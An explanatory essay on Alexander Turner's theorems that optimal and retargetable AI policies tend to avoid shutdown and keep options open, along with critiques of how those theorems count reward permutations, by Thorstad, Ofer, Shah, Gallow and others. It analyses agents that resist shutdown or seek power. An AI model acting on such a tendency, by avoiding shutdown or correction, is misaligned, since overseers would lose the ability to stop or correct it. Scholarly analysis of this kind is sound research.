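# The orbit-counting objection to Turner's theorems that optimal policies seek power

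## What Turner's theorems prove

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that choose perfectly. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and several co-authors proved them between 2019 and 2022. They showed that in certain environments, an agent does best on most goals by staying in operation and keeping its options open. Critics who raise the orbit-counting objection accept the proofs but question how Turner counts "most" goals. He counts them by shuffling rewards among the states of an environment, which may be a poor guide to the goals that actual AI systems will have.

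The informal idea is older than the mathematics. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, such as self-preservation. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will seek it. The second claim needs more argument, since an agent usually has several aims and may refuse to trade one for another. Sceptics have also suspected that the idea rests on anthropomorphism.

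*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) aims to prove a version of the thesis from the structure of the environment alone, without assuming that the agent has human-like instincts. The paper went through several rewrites, and the results below come from the version published in 2021 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### A world with three endings

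The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model an environment as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the chances of moving from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible under a given reward function. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. When γ is small, the agent cares mostly about its next step. At γ = 1, it maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, so states it only passes through don't matter.

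Take a world in which the agent either enters a shutdown state S, and stays there for good, or survives. If it survives, it picks A or B and stays there for good. Let it maximise average reward, so that only the ending counts. Give S, A and B the rewards 3, 1 and 0, and the optimal policy is to shut down. The same three numbers can fall on the three endings in six ways:

| Reward of S | Reward of A | Reward of B | Optimal choice |
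|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Shut down |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Shut down |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | Survive, pick A |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Survive, pick A |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Survive, pick B |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Survive, pick B |

Surviving is optimal in four of the six rows, whatever the sizes of the rewards, because the largest reward falls on each ending equally often and the agent reaches two of the three endings by surviving.

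Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it with a quantity they write as POWER. For a probability distribution D over reward functions, the POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from s onwards under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. If the six rows of the table are equally likely, the POWER of S at γ = 1 is the average of 3, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which is 4/3. An agent that has survived but not yet chosen can take the better of A and B, so the POWER of its state is 7/3.

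These figures depend on D. If all the probability is on the first row, S has a POWER of 3 and the survivor has a POWER of 1. To call the survivor more powerful in general, the authors needed a comparison that holds whatever distribution one starts from.

### The orbit and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. The six rows above are the orbit of (3, 1, 0). Repeated numbers make an orbit smaller. The orbit of (1, 0, 0) has three members, and the orbit of a constant reward function has only one. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a statement about every orbit covers the whole space of reward functions. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions produced by applying each permutation to all its functions at once.

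Definition 6.5 of the paper builds "most" out of orbits. Let f and g be two quantities that depend on the distribution, for example the probability that surviving is optimal and the probability that shutting down is. Then f ≥ g holds "for most" distributions when, for every D,

#{D′ in the orbit of D : f(D′) > g(D′)} ≥ #{D′ in the orbit of D : f(D′) < g(D′)},

where # stands for the number of members. In words, the orbit members that put f ahead are at least as numerous as those that put g ahead. A single known reward function counts as a distribution with all its weight in one place, so the definition applies to it as well. The authors liken the comparison to a vote among orbit members, and concede in a footnote that equal votes amount to a counting measure, although some members may be likelier in practice.

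The definition requires the first count to be greater than or equal to the second, so an even split satisfies it. Thorstad mistakenly prints a strict inequality, although the next sentence has "at least as many". The error matters when checking the theorems because under a constant reward function every choice ties, so both counts are zero and the strict inequality fails.

### The swap

We can show the core of the proof in the toy world. We call R a shutdown function if it gives S a strictly larger reward than both A and B, and a survival function if it gives A or B a strictly larger reward than S.

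1. Take any shutdown function and exchange the rewards of S and A. The largest number now sits on A, so the result is a survival function. It belongs to the same orbit, because it is a permutation of the original.
2. Two different shutdown functions never become the same survival function. A second exchange of S and A restores the original, and one function cannot have two originals.
3. Each shutdown function in an orbit therefore has a survival function of its own, and the shutdown functions cannot be the larger group.
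4. Any remaining members are ties, under which surviving is optimal alongside shutting down. Surviving is thus optimal in at least half of every orbit.

In the table, the exchange takes (3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1) to (0, 3, 1). The two remaining rows, with the 3 on B, make the majority lopsided. An exchange in the other direction can't offset them, because swapping S and A in (1, 0, 3) gives (0, 1, 3), where the agent still survives.

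Turner's earlier results covered only rewards drawn independently for each state from one common distribution. The swap works from any starting distribution, even when an observer already knows the reward function, because the conclusion is about the orbit, not that one function.

The same argument gives a stronger bound when there are more ways to survive. Suppose a survivor can choose among n endings. There are n exchanges, one between S and each surviving ending, so each shutdown function yields n survival functions. These all differ, because each has its largest reward on a different ending. Two different shutdown functions can't yield the same survival function, because the position of its largest reward identifies the exchange, and undoing that exchange recovers the original. Every orbit therefore contains at least n survival functions for each shutdown function, and surviving is optimal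 in at least n/(n+1) of the orbit. For n = 2, that is two thirds, or four of the six rows.

Turner and colleagues had left open whether a million suitable exchanges would guarantee a stronger tendency than one. Turner soon posted the bound informally, with the example of a world where an agent has 10⁵³ choices if it survives and one if it dies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved the bound in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, as part of a wider theory of "retargetable" agents, which need not be optimal.

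The bound depends on the ratio of surviving endings to shutdown endings. One shutdown ending against n surviving ones gives the same guarantee as two against 2n, so splitting every ending into two leaves the bound unchanged, while splitting the endings on only one side changes it. If shutdown has two endings and survival has 51, the surviving side contains 25 separate copies of the shutdown side, and the guarantee is 25/26. Turner conjectured that the slightly higher fraction 51/53 also holds.

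### From the toy world to the published theorems

In most environments, an agent chooses among long courses of action, not just among endings. Proposition 6.9 therefore compares two actions, a and a′, by all the futures that each leaves open, where a future specifies which states the agent visits and when. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states turns every future behind a′ into a future behind a. Then a keeps at least as many options open. If the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking those actions, a is optimal at least as often as a′ in the orbit sense, at every discount rate. If the agent also cannot return to the state where it chose between them after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions. The futures must match exactly, including their timing, and Turner and his coauthors call the necessary symmetries "hard-to-satisfy".

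With average reward, the theorems require less about timing, because only the states or cycles in which the agent finally settles matter. Under Theorem 6.13, if one set of these final cycles contains a relabelled copy of another, and the agent's remaining worthwhile cycles share no states with either set, then optimal policies tend to end in the larger set. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single resting state: if the agent could rest somewhere else, optimal policies tend not to end in that state. A robot may still cross the middle of a room, since the corollary concerns only where it comes to rest. Shutdown is a special case because an agent cannot leave it, so the agent can avoid ending there only by never entering it.

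"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates the corollary with Pac-Man. Moving left leads to a ghost and then a "game over" screen that never changes, while moving right keeps thousands of final cycles within reach. The example keeps the game's rules of movement but replaces its score with a reward function that can assign any numbers to the states. Going right is then optimal for most reward functions, few of which resemble the real score. Turner and Tadepalli reduce the game to three endings, a ghost, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. They list the six permutations of these utilities in the same structure as the table above, and Pac-Man stays alive in four of them.

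The shutdown result is restricted to average reward. Thorstad's simplified version extends it to every discount rate, which is too strong. Suppose an agent that avoids shutdown must pass through a corridor to reach a single final state, and one state has a reward of −1 while every other state has 0. An agent that discounts the future does better to shut down if the penalty is in the corridor or the final state beyond it, and better to survive only if the penalty is in the shutdown state. Shutdown is therefore better in two of the three cases. With average reward, a penalty in the corridor doesn't affect the comparison, which leaves one case favoring each option.

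An appendix to the 2021 paper gives an example in which the optimal policy usually goes to the state with less POWER, so it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3. Going north keeps more final states available, but it is a detour for most reward functions.

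The proofs cover the part of Bostrom's thesis about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### How many environments qualify

The 2021 theorems assume a finite set of states and actions, an agent that observes the full state, and a policy that is exactly optimal. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cautions that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. It also states that its results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems also require the environment to have certain symmetries, and the sharpest dispute over how widely they apply was about how often environments have them.

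In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, archived in *All of Ofer's Comments + Replies*, Ofer complained that the 2021 paper gave no reasonably simple description of the environments it covered and no reason to care about that class. Reversible actions were one source of trouble. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, came to agree that his own plain-language summary needed a caveat, and gave an example with four places, in each of which the agent may stay. From a hub, the agent can visit a side room and come back, or take a one-way path to a second room and then a third. If the four rewards differ, a patient agent goes to the place with the highest reward. It therefore takes the one-way path in half of the permutations of the rewards and visits the side room in only a quarter, even though the side room leaves all four places within reach and the path leaves only two.

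This example does not contradict the theorems, because it does not meet their conditions. Turner replied with a simpler rule for average reward, which is to look for a state where two actions lead to sets of final cycles that do not overlap, and where one set contains a copy of the other. A reversible action fails this test because the agent can go back and take the other action. Shutdown meets the no-overlap condition because the agent cannot reach any other state from it. Turner agreed that the paper should have explained this better.

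Ofer also described a one-way street of five places, where the agent can stop at any place or move on, and the last place is equivalent to shutdown. Staying at the first place preserves the most options, but most reward functions make it optimal to advance, because the best place lies further along. Turner replied that most optimal policies still stop before the end, and both are right. If the five places have different rewards, the last place is best in only one fifth of the permutations of those rewards, and a patient agent leaves the first place in four fifths of them. The theorem about final destinations therefore holds in this example, even though the optimal steps tend not to preserve options.

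The paper also suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, since breaking it removes options. Ofer again answered with an exchange, this time swapping "intact" and "broken" in the description of every state. This turns each reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so neither group has a majority. Turner accepted that agents might well break the vase eventually and limited the claim to the robot's next move, but Ofer rejected the narrower claim too.

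Randomness is the more serious difficulty. If Pac-Man's ghosts move at random and their positions form part of the state, a surviving player cannot be certain of reaching any particular final screen, whereas dying immediately leads to one certain screen. Relabelling states cannot turn a certain outcome into a random one, so Corollary 6.14 no longer applies. The paper notes that irregular randomness can make the symmetry hard to satisfy. Turner also replied that environments that almost have the symmetry should almost obey the theorems, and he sketched a continuity argument without a full proof. He pointed to Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and SafeLife, a test environment for avoiding side effects, as evidence that the environments people care about mostly have the right structure.

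The theorems give sufficient conditions, so their conclusion can still hold when those conditions fail. But enough randomness can reverse the majority. In a version of the toy world, a fair coin chooses between A and B instead of the agent, and one ending has a reward of −1 while the other two have 0. If the penalty is on S, surviving is optimal. If it is on A or B, surviving carries a 50% chance of incurring it, so shutting down is optimal. Shutdown is therefore optimal in two of the three permutations. This is an extreme case because the coin removes the survivor's choice entirely, whereas Turner's continuity argument is about slight departures from symmetry. The exchange with Ofer did not settle where Pac-Man with wandering ghosts falls between a slight departure and this extreme.

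## Whether counting permutations is a natural measure

In the toy world, surviving is optimal in four of the six rows. Using that count to predict an agent's behavior requires a probability for each row, which the theorems do not provide.

### Unequal likelihoods

Suppose the agent's designers want it to shut down when its work is done, and usually manage to give it a reward function to match. Each of the two rows that favour shutdown then has a probability of 45%, and each of the other four has 2.5%. Surviving is optimal with a probability of only 10%. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because surviving is still optimal for four of the six permutations, even though those four are unlikely.

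The count becomes a probability if the prior over reward functions is exchangeable, meaning that permuting the states doesn't change it. Every member of an orbit is then equally likely, so surviving is optimal with probability two thirds. Turner and colleagues prove the general version in an appendix. An exchangeable prior is the only member of its own orbit. At least half of that orbit must favour the majority option at least weakly, so the prior itself must. Independent draws from a common distribution are exchangeable, but independence isn't required. Six equally likely rows are exchangeable too, even though a 3 on S rules out a 3 on A.

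The argument for an exchangeable prior is that someone who knows the states only by their labels has no reason to expect the highest reward on one rather than another. But most people know more about the states than their labels, and an exchangeable prior leaves that knowledge out. For example, it makes a given reward exactly as likely to fall on a state where a patient recovers as on one where the patient dies.

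The predicted tendency does appear when values are random. A commenter on Turner's work described a chess program that scored positions at random. When it searched further ahead, it beat versions of itself that searched less, apparently because it chose moves that left its pieces more mobile. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest random score. Designers of AI systems don't choose rewards at random, and Turner and his coauthors accept this. Besides their footnote about the counting measure, they write in their discussion section that "we have prior information", since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to pick out the orbit members that do not reward harmful power-seeking.

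An earlier abstract of the paper stated a seemingly stronger result, "for most prior beliefs one might have about the agent's reward function". This wording counts priors instead of reward functions. The designers' prior from above, with 90% on shutdown, has an orbit of three priors, including itself. Exchanging S and A moves the two 45% weights to the rows where A has the 3, and exchanging S and B moves them to the rows where B has it. Under each of these new priors, surviving is optimal with a probability of 95%. Most of the priors in the orbit therefore favour surviving, but a person who holds the original one should expect shutdown with a probability of 90%. Giving the three priors equal credence gives each row a probability of one sixth, which is the equal weighting that the abstract's wording seemed to avoid.

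### A simplicity prior

A less arbitrary replacement for equal weights is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to reward functions that shorter programs can compute. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Turner argued in 2021 that such a prior cannot give negligible weight to reward functions whose optimal policies seek power.

1. Take a reward function under which shutting down is strictly best, and the shortest program that computes it.
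2. Add code that exchanges S and A before the program looks up a reward. The new function makes surviving strictly best. Call the length of the added code c bits.
3. The new function has a program at most c bits longer than the old one, so it has at least 2⁻ᶜ times the old one's weight.
4. As in the swap proof, different functions stay different after the exchange, so the ratio carries over to the totals:

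P(surviving strictly best) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × P(shutting down strictly best).

Turner called the resulting probability "non-negligible", but if c is 100 bits, the factor is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even if c is only 15 bits, it is 1 in 32,768. Shutdown also gets a similar guarantee, because whenever one surviving ending has the highest reward, exchanging it with S produces a shutdown function. The argument therefore gives both outcomes a minimum probability but doesn't show which is more likely.

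Turner agreed that the bound was weak and gave several reasons to think the true probability is far higher. His best reason is that the bound covers only survival functions made by adding an exchange to a shutdown function, while many survival functions have short programs of their own. For example, "reward 1 in A and 0 elsewhere" should take about as many bits as the shutdown function "reward 1 in S and 0 elsewhere". He also noted that the proof uses only one permutation when many would work, and doesn't account for how many more options survival offers. He added that if the bound were nearly tight, the permuted version of the prior would favour power-seeking almost with certainty, which is troubling if a permutation resembles a mistake a designer could make. He did not claim that survival functions must have most of the probability, because some programming languages might make shutdown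 functions especially easy to express.

Rohin Shah initially defended a stronger conclusion. When a reader asked whether a simplicity prior would make the results "go out the window", Shah replied that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. He argued that for every function whose optimal policies do not seek power, there are N functions whose optimal policies do, each more complex by at most a small constant.

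Ofer pointed out that the N functions need N different permutations, and a program has to specify which one it uses. If that takes n bits, each permuted function has only 2⁻ⁿ times the original weight. For the N functions together to outweigh the original, n would have to be smaller than log₂ N, but telling N permutations apart takes at least log₂ N bits. Shah added a term for those bits and made the weaker claim that power-seeking was at worst a little less probable. Ofer then objected to treating the rest of the program's length as a small constant. The program must search for a permutation that suits the environment, so it has to contain a description of the environment, which gets longer as the environment grows. Even a very simple environment would need well over 100 bits. Shah retracted the original claim. He still expected similar results in practice, but thought the case for them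 was weaker and the effect probably smaller.

Ofer's point also limits Turner's appeal to the many available permutations. Under a standard simplicity prior, the factors 2⁻ᶜ for the different permutations sum to at most 1, so adding them up can raise the guaranteed weight of the survival functions to at most that of the shutdown functions. Any majority for surviving would have to come from survival functions that are simple in their own right, which the orbit argument doesn't cover.

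### How finely to divide the outcomes

Someone who gives every permutation equal weight must still decide which outcomes to count as separate states. Suppose ten harmless sleep states replace the shutdown state S, and an agent that gives up surviving can choose among them. There are now twelve endings, and the agent survives only in A and B. If all the rewards differ, surviving is optimal for one sixth of the permutations, down from two thirds. The sleep states contain five separate copies of the surviving side, so the same theorems now imply that sleep is optimal for most permutations.

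Thorstad builds an objection on this idea by modifying an environment in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. He replaces the shutdown state with a network he calls Dreamland. Every state in Dreamland is one step from every other, and the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so entering it tends to be optimal at every discount rate. Its states can be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

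Turner and colleagues then face a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise the dream states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but making it means giving up the style of argument that produced the original result. If a thousand dream states count for no more than one shutdown state, then the fact that shutdown is a single state cannot explain why agents avoid it.

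A defender could object that a real Dreamland would need to contain more outcomes than an agent could reach outside it. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Turner's example of extreme imbalance gave a surviving agent 10⁵³ options, and 180 bits of computer memory have more than 10⁵⁴ possible settings. A surviving agent could write to much more memory than that, so dividing outcomes equally finely everywhere would probably still favour surviving. But that division would treat every setting of every memory chip as an outcome with its own reward, and hardly any goal that a designer might write down has that form.

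In later work on rewards built from features, Turner himself called it unrealistic to assume that every permutation of a specifiable goal is also specifiable. In Pac-Man, for example, players score points for eating dots. Most permutations of that score would give a high reward to one screen and a low reward to a nearly identical one, with no simple rule behind the difference. So Turner let rewards depend only on chosen features of a state, and permuted the weights of those features instead.

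In the world with ten sleep states, the answer then depends on how the features are defined. If all ten share the feature "asleep" while A and B have one each, surviving is optimal in two thirds of the permutations of three different feature weights. If the only features are "asleep" and "awake", the share is one half. If each ending is its own feature, the share is one sixth again. The agent has the same choices in all three cases. Grouping the sleep states under one feature makes precise the reply that a sophisticated agent would value them alike, and it restores the majority for surviving. But it adds an assumption about what agents value, and a different grouping removes the majority.

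Turner's own examples also show that the choice of features can either strengthen the guarantee or make the theorems inapplicable. In one small grid, the left path leads only to triangles and the right path leads to a circle and a star. The original theorems guarantee that going right is optimal for at least half of the permutations of any reward function over the grid's states. When the reward depends only on shape, the guarantee rises to two thirds. In another grid, the features are the agent's coordinates, which are negative on the left and positive on the right. The agent goes right if both weights are positive and left if both are negative. Permuting the weights does not change this, so the theorems do not apply.

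He also considered the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources a player holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent should learn to gather that resource, and so to stay in the game. If all the weights are negative, it should learn to throw its resources away. Whether power-seeking is typical then depends on which weights designers would plausibly choose. Turner's general condition is that whenever a plausible goal favours the smaller set of outcomes, its permuted versions must be plausible too. This condition is more realistic than admitting every permutation, but it still counts all plausible goals equally.

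The strength of the tendency also depends on whether an agent cares about where it ends up, what it sees along the way, or what it does. Turner compared these possibilities in a world where an agent flips pixels in an image. In a smaller version, an agent has a screen and two buttons, marked 0 and 1. On its first move, the agent either switches itself off or stays on. It then makes three button presses. While the agent is on, the screen shows the last digit it pressed. Once it is off, the screen stays blank and the buttons do nothing.

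| What utility depends on | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | Share of permutations that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The sequence of screens and button presses | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

The shares assume that all the utilities differ. With more button presses, the share in the middle row approaches 1, while the other two do not change. This matches Turner's finding that the tendency is strong for utilities over histories of observations, moderate for rewards over states, and absent for utilities over histories of actions and observations. In the last case, he wrote, optimal behaviour tends to look like random twitching. He concluded that the tendency comes from caring about what happens in the world rather than about one's own actions. The 2021 paper was meant to derive power-seeking from the structure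 of the environment, but the environment is identical in all three rows.

Turner joined the exchange between Shah and Ofer, noting that a short program can reward any chosen action at any chosen moment. He therefore expected a simplicity prior to leave his conclusion about histories of actions largely intact. He had concluded that there was no tendency to seek power in that case, so his point did not support Shah's claim about power-seeking.

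### Sampling goals at random

Philosophers have studied the same question without orbits by asking what an agent with randomly selected goals would do. Christian Tarsney takes this approach in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). His "random agent" maximises expected utility under a randomly generated utility function and picks at random among tied options. Roughly, an instrumental goal is convergent if such an agent is likely to choose in line with it. The randomness represents ignorance of an agent's final goals.

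J. Dmitri Gallow samples desires at random in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, he finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards preserving its desires and towards "choices which afford more choices later on", but is not guaranteed to act in either way. The second bias is close to what Turner proved, so the tendency to keep options open is not just a product of counting orbits.

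Gallow draws a much weaker conclusion. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might close options, for instance by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. A bias towards keeping options open is also different from a bias towards making them as secure as possible. Gallow holds that showing agents to be power-seeking in a problematic sense requires more substantive assumptions about what they are like and what motivates them.

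Random sampling still requires a probability distribution, and an exchangeable one reproduces the orbit majorities. The advantage of sampling is that the author has to state the distribution, so a critic can dispute it directly, whereas a claim about "most" reward functions leaves it implicit.

### What a safe goal costs to specify

The best way to defend the orbit theorems is to drop the claim that they measure probability. Under the theorems' conditions, every orbit contains reward functions for which keeping options open is optimal, or at least tied for optimal. So no list of reward values is safe under every assignment of those values to states. A designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown must supply information about which state gets which reward.

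Turner illustrated this with a Minesweeper board on which every tile either hides a mine or has a mirror image that does. Adding a few instructions to reflect the choice turns any short program that picks a safe tile into one that picks a mine. Safe procedures therefore can't be much simpler or faster than unsafe ones. This claim doesn't require equal weights, and it holds despite Ofer's objection as long as "much" allows for the length of the added code.

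The claim is also modest, because singling out shutdown takes little information. If shutdown is one of n + 1 equally weighted endings, specifying it takes log₂(n + 1) bits. For Turner's 10⁵³ options, that is about 176 bits, or 22 bytes. A designer can specify it in one line, with a reward of 1 for shutting down and 0 for everything else, but the resulting agent is useless. Designers want a goal that makes the agent do useful work and still accept shutdown, and the theorems don't quantify how much information it takes to specify one.

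One of Turner's readers tried to fill this gap by changing the comparison. Adding a permutation to a simple shutdown function gives a power-seeking function that is only c bits longer. A function that captures what people want is probably much longer, so a simplicity prior would favour the power-seeking function. Turner found the idea plausible but was unsure that it worked. He noted that the simplest function is probably a constant one, which favours no option. The argument therefore has to start from the simplest function that prefers one option. It also needs an estimate of how complex human values are, which the theorems don't provide.

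## What the counts say about one trained agent

Turner and colleagues write that their results apply "not just to distributions over reward functions, but to individual reward functions". This is correct but easy to misread, because the theorem's guarantee for an individual function concerns that function's whole orbit. Suppose a developer knows that the agent in the toy world has the reward function (3, 1, 0), with the 3 on shutdown. The theorem covers this function, but the agent still shuts down. If the developer had given it (1, 3, 0), the agent would survive, yet the guarantee would be identical because both functions belong to the same orbit. Someone who knows which row of the table applies can read off the optimal choice without the theorem.

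Thorstad illustrates this with the two-room environment behind his Dreamland example. His agent assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, at most 2 to anything in the left room and at most 1 to anything in the right room, so she shuts down. If the agent maximises average reward, shutdown is strictly best in only 321 of the 1,680 distinct permutations of her values, about 19%. Thorstad calls talk of such permutations "motivationally inert", because the agent acts only on the values she has.

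### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad then considers how the permutations could matter. He thinks the most natural reading is that the agent was lucky. On this reading, a slightly different design or training environment could easily have produced permuted values, so developers who train many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad doubts this because of how people acquire their values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Different parents and a different upbringing would have changed him, but it isn't plausible that they could easily have swapped those two numbers. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from one half to three quarters, but does little to raise the chance that he would have become a criminal. He expects the same of a superintelligent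 agent with some capacity for moral learning and reasonable, if imperfect, training data. He also notes that the 2021 model contains no training or value learning, which makes the claim about luck hard to assess within it.

Whether the number of bad options matters depends on how training goes wrong. Suppose developers intend shutdown to be worth 3 and every alternative to be worth 2, but training adds a separate random error to the value of each alternative. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that at least one alternative ends up worth more than shutdown is below half a percent with ten alternatives, about 35% with a thousand, and almost 99% with ten thousand. The number of options matters a great deal in this case, contrary to what Thorstad's example suggests. But if training adds a single error from the same distribution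 to all the alternatives, the chance is about 0.04% however many there are.

A neural network tends to treat similar outcomes similarly, so its errors about them are unlikely to be independent. Real training probably falls somewhere between the two cases. Estimating the risk would require knowing how large the errors are, how strongly they are correlated and how large a margin the developers left, none of which can be learned from an orbit.

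### Retargetable procedures

Turner and Tadepalli apply the permutation to the procedure that produces a decision. The procedure takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and gives each set of outcomes a probability. It is retargetable from a set A to a set B if there is a single permutation φ such that, for every θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

Whenever the procedure favours A, applying φ to its parameter makes it favour B. In the reduced Pac-Man game, let A be death by ghost and B the two kinds of fruit. A procedure that picks the outcome with the highest utility is retargetable from A to B, because whenever it picks the ghost, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry makes it pick the cherry. The swap proof relies only on this property, so it no longer requires an optimal agent.

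A procedure can be retargetable in this sense without responding to its parameter, here the utilities. Picking an outcome at random ignores the utilities but still qualifies, because the condition applies only when a procedure favours the ghost over the two fruits together, and random choice never does. A "stubborn" procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, since no change to the utilities affects it.

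The definition covers many decision rules. Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for agents that maximise expected utility, agents that minimise it, Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose better outcomes with exponentially higher probability, and satisficers, which choose at random among outcomes above some threshold. More generally, the result holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

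The strength of the tendency varies with the decision rule. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann-rational agent each favour survival in four of the six permutations. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 favours it in only two, and is equally likely to live or die in the other four. The paper's caption gives two thirds for all these rules, which doesn't match the paper's figures for the satisficer. The theorem still holds, because no permutation makes the satisficer favour death.

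The paper's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether training will produce an agent that leaves the first room. They first let the reward depend on the exact image on the screen after 1,000 steps. Leaving the room makes far more images reachable, so an agent that picks the best reachable image leaves under most permutations.

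Turner and Tadepalli then consider a more realistic reward, the sum of fixed values for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room whatever these values are, so it isn't retargetable away from that room. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. They argue that if this algorithm trained an agent to stay with the key in the first room, swapping the values of the key and the sword would make it train one that leaves. They speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

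This argument assumes that every item has a positive value and that the algorithm learns to collect what it is rewarded for. But the agent can also finish with both the key and the sword. With positive values, holding both is always better than holding the key alone, so an agent that learns the best policy leaves the room even before any values are exchanged. As in the StarCraft II example, the tendency comes from the assumption that developers reward collecting things, not from counting permutations.

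The choice of what to permute can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it starts by climbing down the ladder. A procedure that is retargetable over first moves tends to choose one of the four fatal moves, while one that is retargetable over final outcomes tends to climb down and live. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference and regard retargetability over actions as less concerning but also less useful.

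Some changes that developers make resemble a permutation. Sending a delivery robot to one room instead of another swaps only the rewards of those two destinations. But the shutdown result requires a swap between shutdown and a task, and a developer who wants the robot to accept shutdown would keep that part of the reward fixed from one job to the next. More routine changes, such as adding data or adjusting a penalty, alter many values slightly, so the new rewards aren't a permutation of the old ones. A sign error in the code is closer to what the theorem requires. It reverses the ranking of the outcomes, so an agent given the reward (3, 1, 0) acts as if it had been given (0, 1, 3), and it survives. But this mistake gives no reason to count the other four permutations.

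The commenter CarolusRenniusVitellius drew a similar conclusion in a comment on markov's *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), a post announcing new explanatory articles on AI safety. The commenter argued that the theorems apply to "ensembles of agents" and show that picking θ at random will tend to produce an agent that seeks power. But reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output, is meant to concentrate probability on the values of θ that people like.

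The commenter's example was a game that an agent can end at any of a million steps, where each possible reward function rewards stopping at one particular step. For 99.96% of these reward functions, the best policy continues past step 436. A developer can still train an agent to stop at step 436 by rewarding it for stopping there. Jannes Elstner, who wrote the article on the power-seeking theorems, agreed with the point about ensembles as it applied to Turner's own work.

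### Goals that fit the training data

The main attempt to draw conclusions about trained agents counts only the goals that training has not ruled out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were consistent with that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

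Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training selects this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They then put the agent in a new state from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down or do something else, and no reward is negative. The proof adapts the swap:

1. Take a compatible goal for which shutting down is best in the new state. Training never visited the shutdown state, or any other state the agent can now reach, so their rewards had no effect on what the agent received in training.
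2. Exchange the reward of shutdown with that of a recurrent state, meaning one the agent can keep returning to. The larger reward now falls on the recurrent state.
3. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but can collect the recurrent state's reward repeatedly. If it discounts the future lightly enough, it now prefers to stay on.
4. Each of n suitable recurrent states gives a different new goal, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, counting ties.

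If the agent is in an unfamiliar building with nine rooms where it can stay, the bound is 90%. Rooms count only if the agent cares enough about the future. With a discount rate of 0.9, a room counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. With a discount rate of 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

Two features of this set-up favour survival before any counting begins. First, an agent that shuts down receives the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in Turner's model it keeps receiving that reward forever. Second, rewards cannot be negative. If every room instead gave a reward of −1 per step and shutdown gave −1 once, shutting down would be best, and swapping rewards between states would not change this because they are all equal.

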